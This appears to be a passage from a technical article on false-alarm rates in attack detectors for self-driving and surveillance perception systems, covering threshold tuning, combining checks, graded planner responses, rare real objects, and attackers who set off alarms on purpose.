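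Filtering over time does reduce false alarms in practice. *LSRE* (2025) describes a monitor for risky driving situations that raised false alarms in 8.29% of frames during 30 minutes of routine simulated driving. Smoothing the output over time reduced this to 0.98%. At ten frames per second, that would still be about 350 frames with false alarms an hour.

### Adjusting thresholds and combining checks

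Man and colleagues suggest training separate PercepGuard networks for residential streets and highways, because objects of the same class move differently there. Muller and colleagues suggest a looser overlap threshold for a security camera that watches a large open area than for a car. Neither change adds noticeable delay if the system's location is already known.

The gain is probably small compared with what is needed. Training PercepGuard on real instead of simulated video cut its false alarm rate on real video by a factor of about three, far short of the 90,000 needed. An attacker could also choose a place where the thresholds are loose. Roadworks can also put pedestrians on a highway.

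Combining checks can reduce false alarms much further, at least on paper. Suppose two checks each have a false alarm rate of 5% per track and detect 99% of attacks, with independent errors:

| Rule | False alarm rate per track | False alarms per hour | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 90 | 99% |
| Alarm if both agree | 0.25% | 4.5 | 98% |
| Alarm if either one does | 9.75% | 176 | 99.99% |

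If both checks must agree, about one alarm in 250 is real instead of one in 5,000. However, checks that use the same camera tend to fail together, for example when motion blur distorts both the boxes and the body parts. Requiring agreement also means the pair can detect only attacks that both checks detect. PercepGuard misses hijackings, so a system that required its agreement would miss them too, even though VOGUES can detect them.

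Muller and colleagues recommend running VOGUES alongside other defenses to cover more attacks, which means accepting an alarm from any of them. The false alarms then add up, so each added check must have a low false alarm rate. If the checks run in parallel, accepting any alarm doesn't delay the first one, but requiring agreement means waiting for the slowest check. PercepGuard takes about a second at the frame rate of its test data, and ADoPT takes at least 2.1 seconds.

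### Warning the planner

A vehicle doesn't have to brake at every alarm. In the base-rate example, an alarm raises the chance that a track is under attack from one in 100,000 to one in 5,000. That may justify more caution, but not an emergency stop.

Muller and colleagues propose a response that grows stronger as alarms repeat. After a single alarm, a vehicle drives more cautiously, and after several in a row it may hand control to a human driver. In surveillance, one alarm notifies a guard and repeated alarms sound a siren. They also plan to replace the yes-or-no alarm with a continuous score, such as the overlap between an object and its parts.

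The planning software could then choose an action that is safe under both interpretations. If the detector reports a "person" ahead moving at 40 mph and PercepGuard's network predicts a car, the vehicle can slow down and leave a longer gap. That is reasonable whichever is right, whereas stopping on a highway makes sense only if a person really is in the road. The warning adds no delay because the planner receives it at the first alarm. The drawback is slower driving, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) likewise counts unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability.

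The planner can also ignore alarms about objects that don't affect its path. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much speed a car would lose to phantom objects and how hard it would have to brake or steer for missed ones. On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below the paper's chosen thresholds for a serious effect. If false alarms followed the same pattern, only 6 to 32 of the 90 an hour would matter. Kaul and colleagues warn that their measures cannot replace tests in which the vehicle reacts to the errors.

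### Real objects that move unusually

Some false alarms come from correct observations of rare things. A person on an electric scooter has the upright outline of a pedestrian but may travel at 15 mph. Muller and colleagues mention a driver who starts to change lanes and then swerves back, which PercepGuard can mistake for an attack. An ordinary umbrella usually triggered a false alarm in Xie and colleagues' rebuilt version of VOGUES.

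Requiring repeated alarms does not help here, because the scooter rider's motion keeps triggering the check. If one track in 200 is such a rider and the check flags 80% of them, these riders alone cause about seven false alarms an hour. An average false alarm rate can understate this problem if the test videos contain few scooters.

A designer can add scooter riders to the training data, but this makes some attacks harder to detect. Once the network learns that a "person" can travel at 15 mph, it is less likely to flag a car moving at that speed when an attacker has made the detector label it "person". A separate class for scooter riders would avoid this, provided that the detector can recognize them reliably.

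A car on a trailer moves at a normal speed for a car, so PercepGuard would probably accept it. But it may face backwards, and it stays only a metre or two from the vehicle towing it, which in ordinary traffic would suggest an imminent collision. PhySense treats vehicles that close together as interacting, and its rules might not include towing. Software that predicts paths can also mispredict towed vehicles, as it did when two Waymo cars hit a towed pickup in Phoenix.

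In other cases, the label is wrong although nobody is attacking. If a bus carries a life-size photograph of a person, the detector may report a person moving at 40 mph. An alarm would correctly flag the label but would count as false in the base-rate calculation. This is another reason to treat alarms as warnings of possible perception errors, not as proof of an attack.

Poor handling of real road users has already caused false braking. According to Reuters' *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles*, Zoox robotaxis braked unexpectedly when cyclists or motorcyclists were near or approached quickly. Two motorcyclists were injured in rear-end collisions before Zoox recalled the vehicles and updated their software.

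### Attackers who want an alarm

An attacker may want to stop a vehicle, for example to rob it, block a road or cause a rear-end collision. If the vehicle stops at every alarm, the attacker only has to trigger the check, not evade it.

Deliberately causing a false alarm is much easier than evading detection. Simulated patches not designed to evade PercepGuard nearly always set it off when they changed the label, so an old attack that no longer deceives the vehicle could still make it stop. VisionGuard responds to an alarm with a safe stop, and a road sign detected only intermittently might be enough to trigger one. Man and colleagues suggest changing the camera's angle or focal length at random so that attackers can't predict the track. This would make evasion harder, but it would not prevent deliberate false alarms, which don't require a precise track.

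In a city, the added danger may be small, because anyone can already stop a driverless car by stepping in front of it. On a highway, an attacker can put a pattern on the back of a truck without the danger of stepping into traffic. The attacker gains less if the car responds more mildly, such as by leaving a longer gap.

An attacker can also use repeated false alarms to prepare for another attack. If they set off a surveillance camera's check every night, the guards may start to ignore it or the operator may raise its threshold. The system could leave the threshold unchanged and record where each alarm occurred, so that a cluster of alarms at one junction or doorway prompts someone to inspect it.
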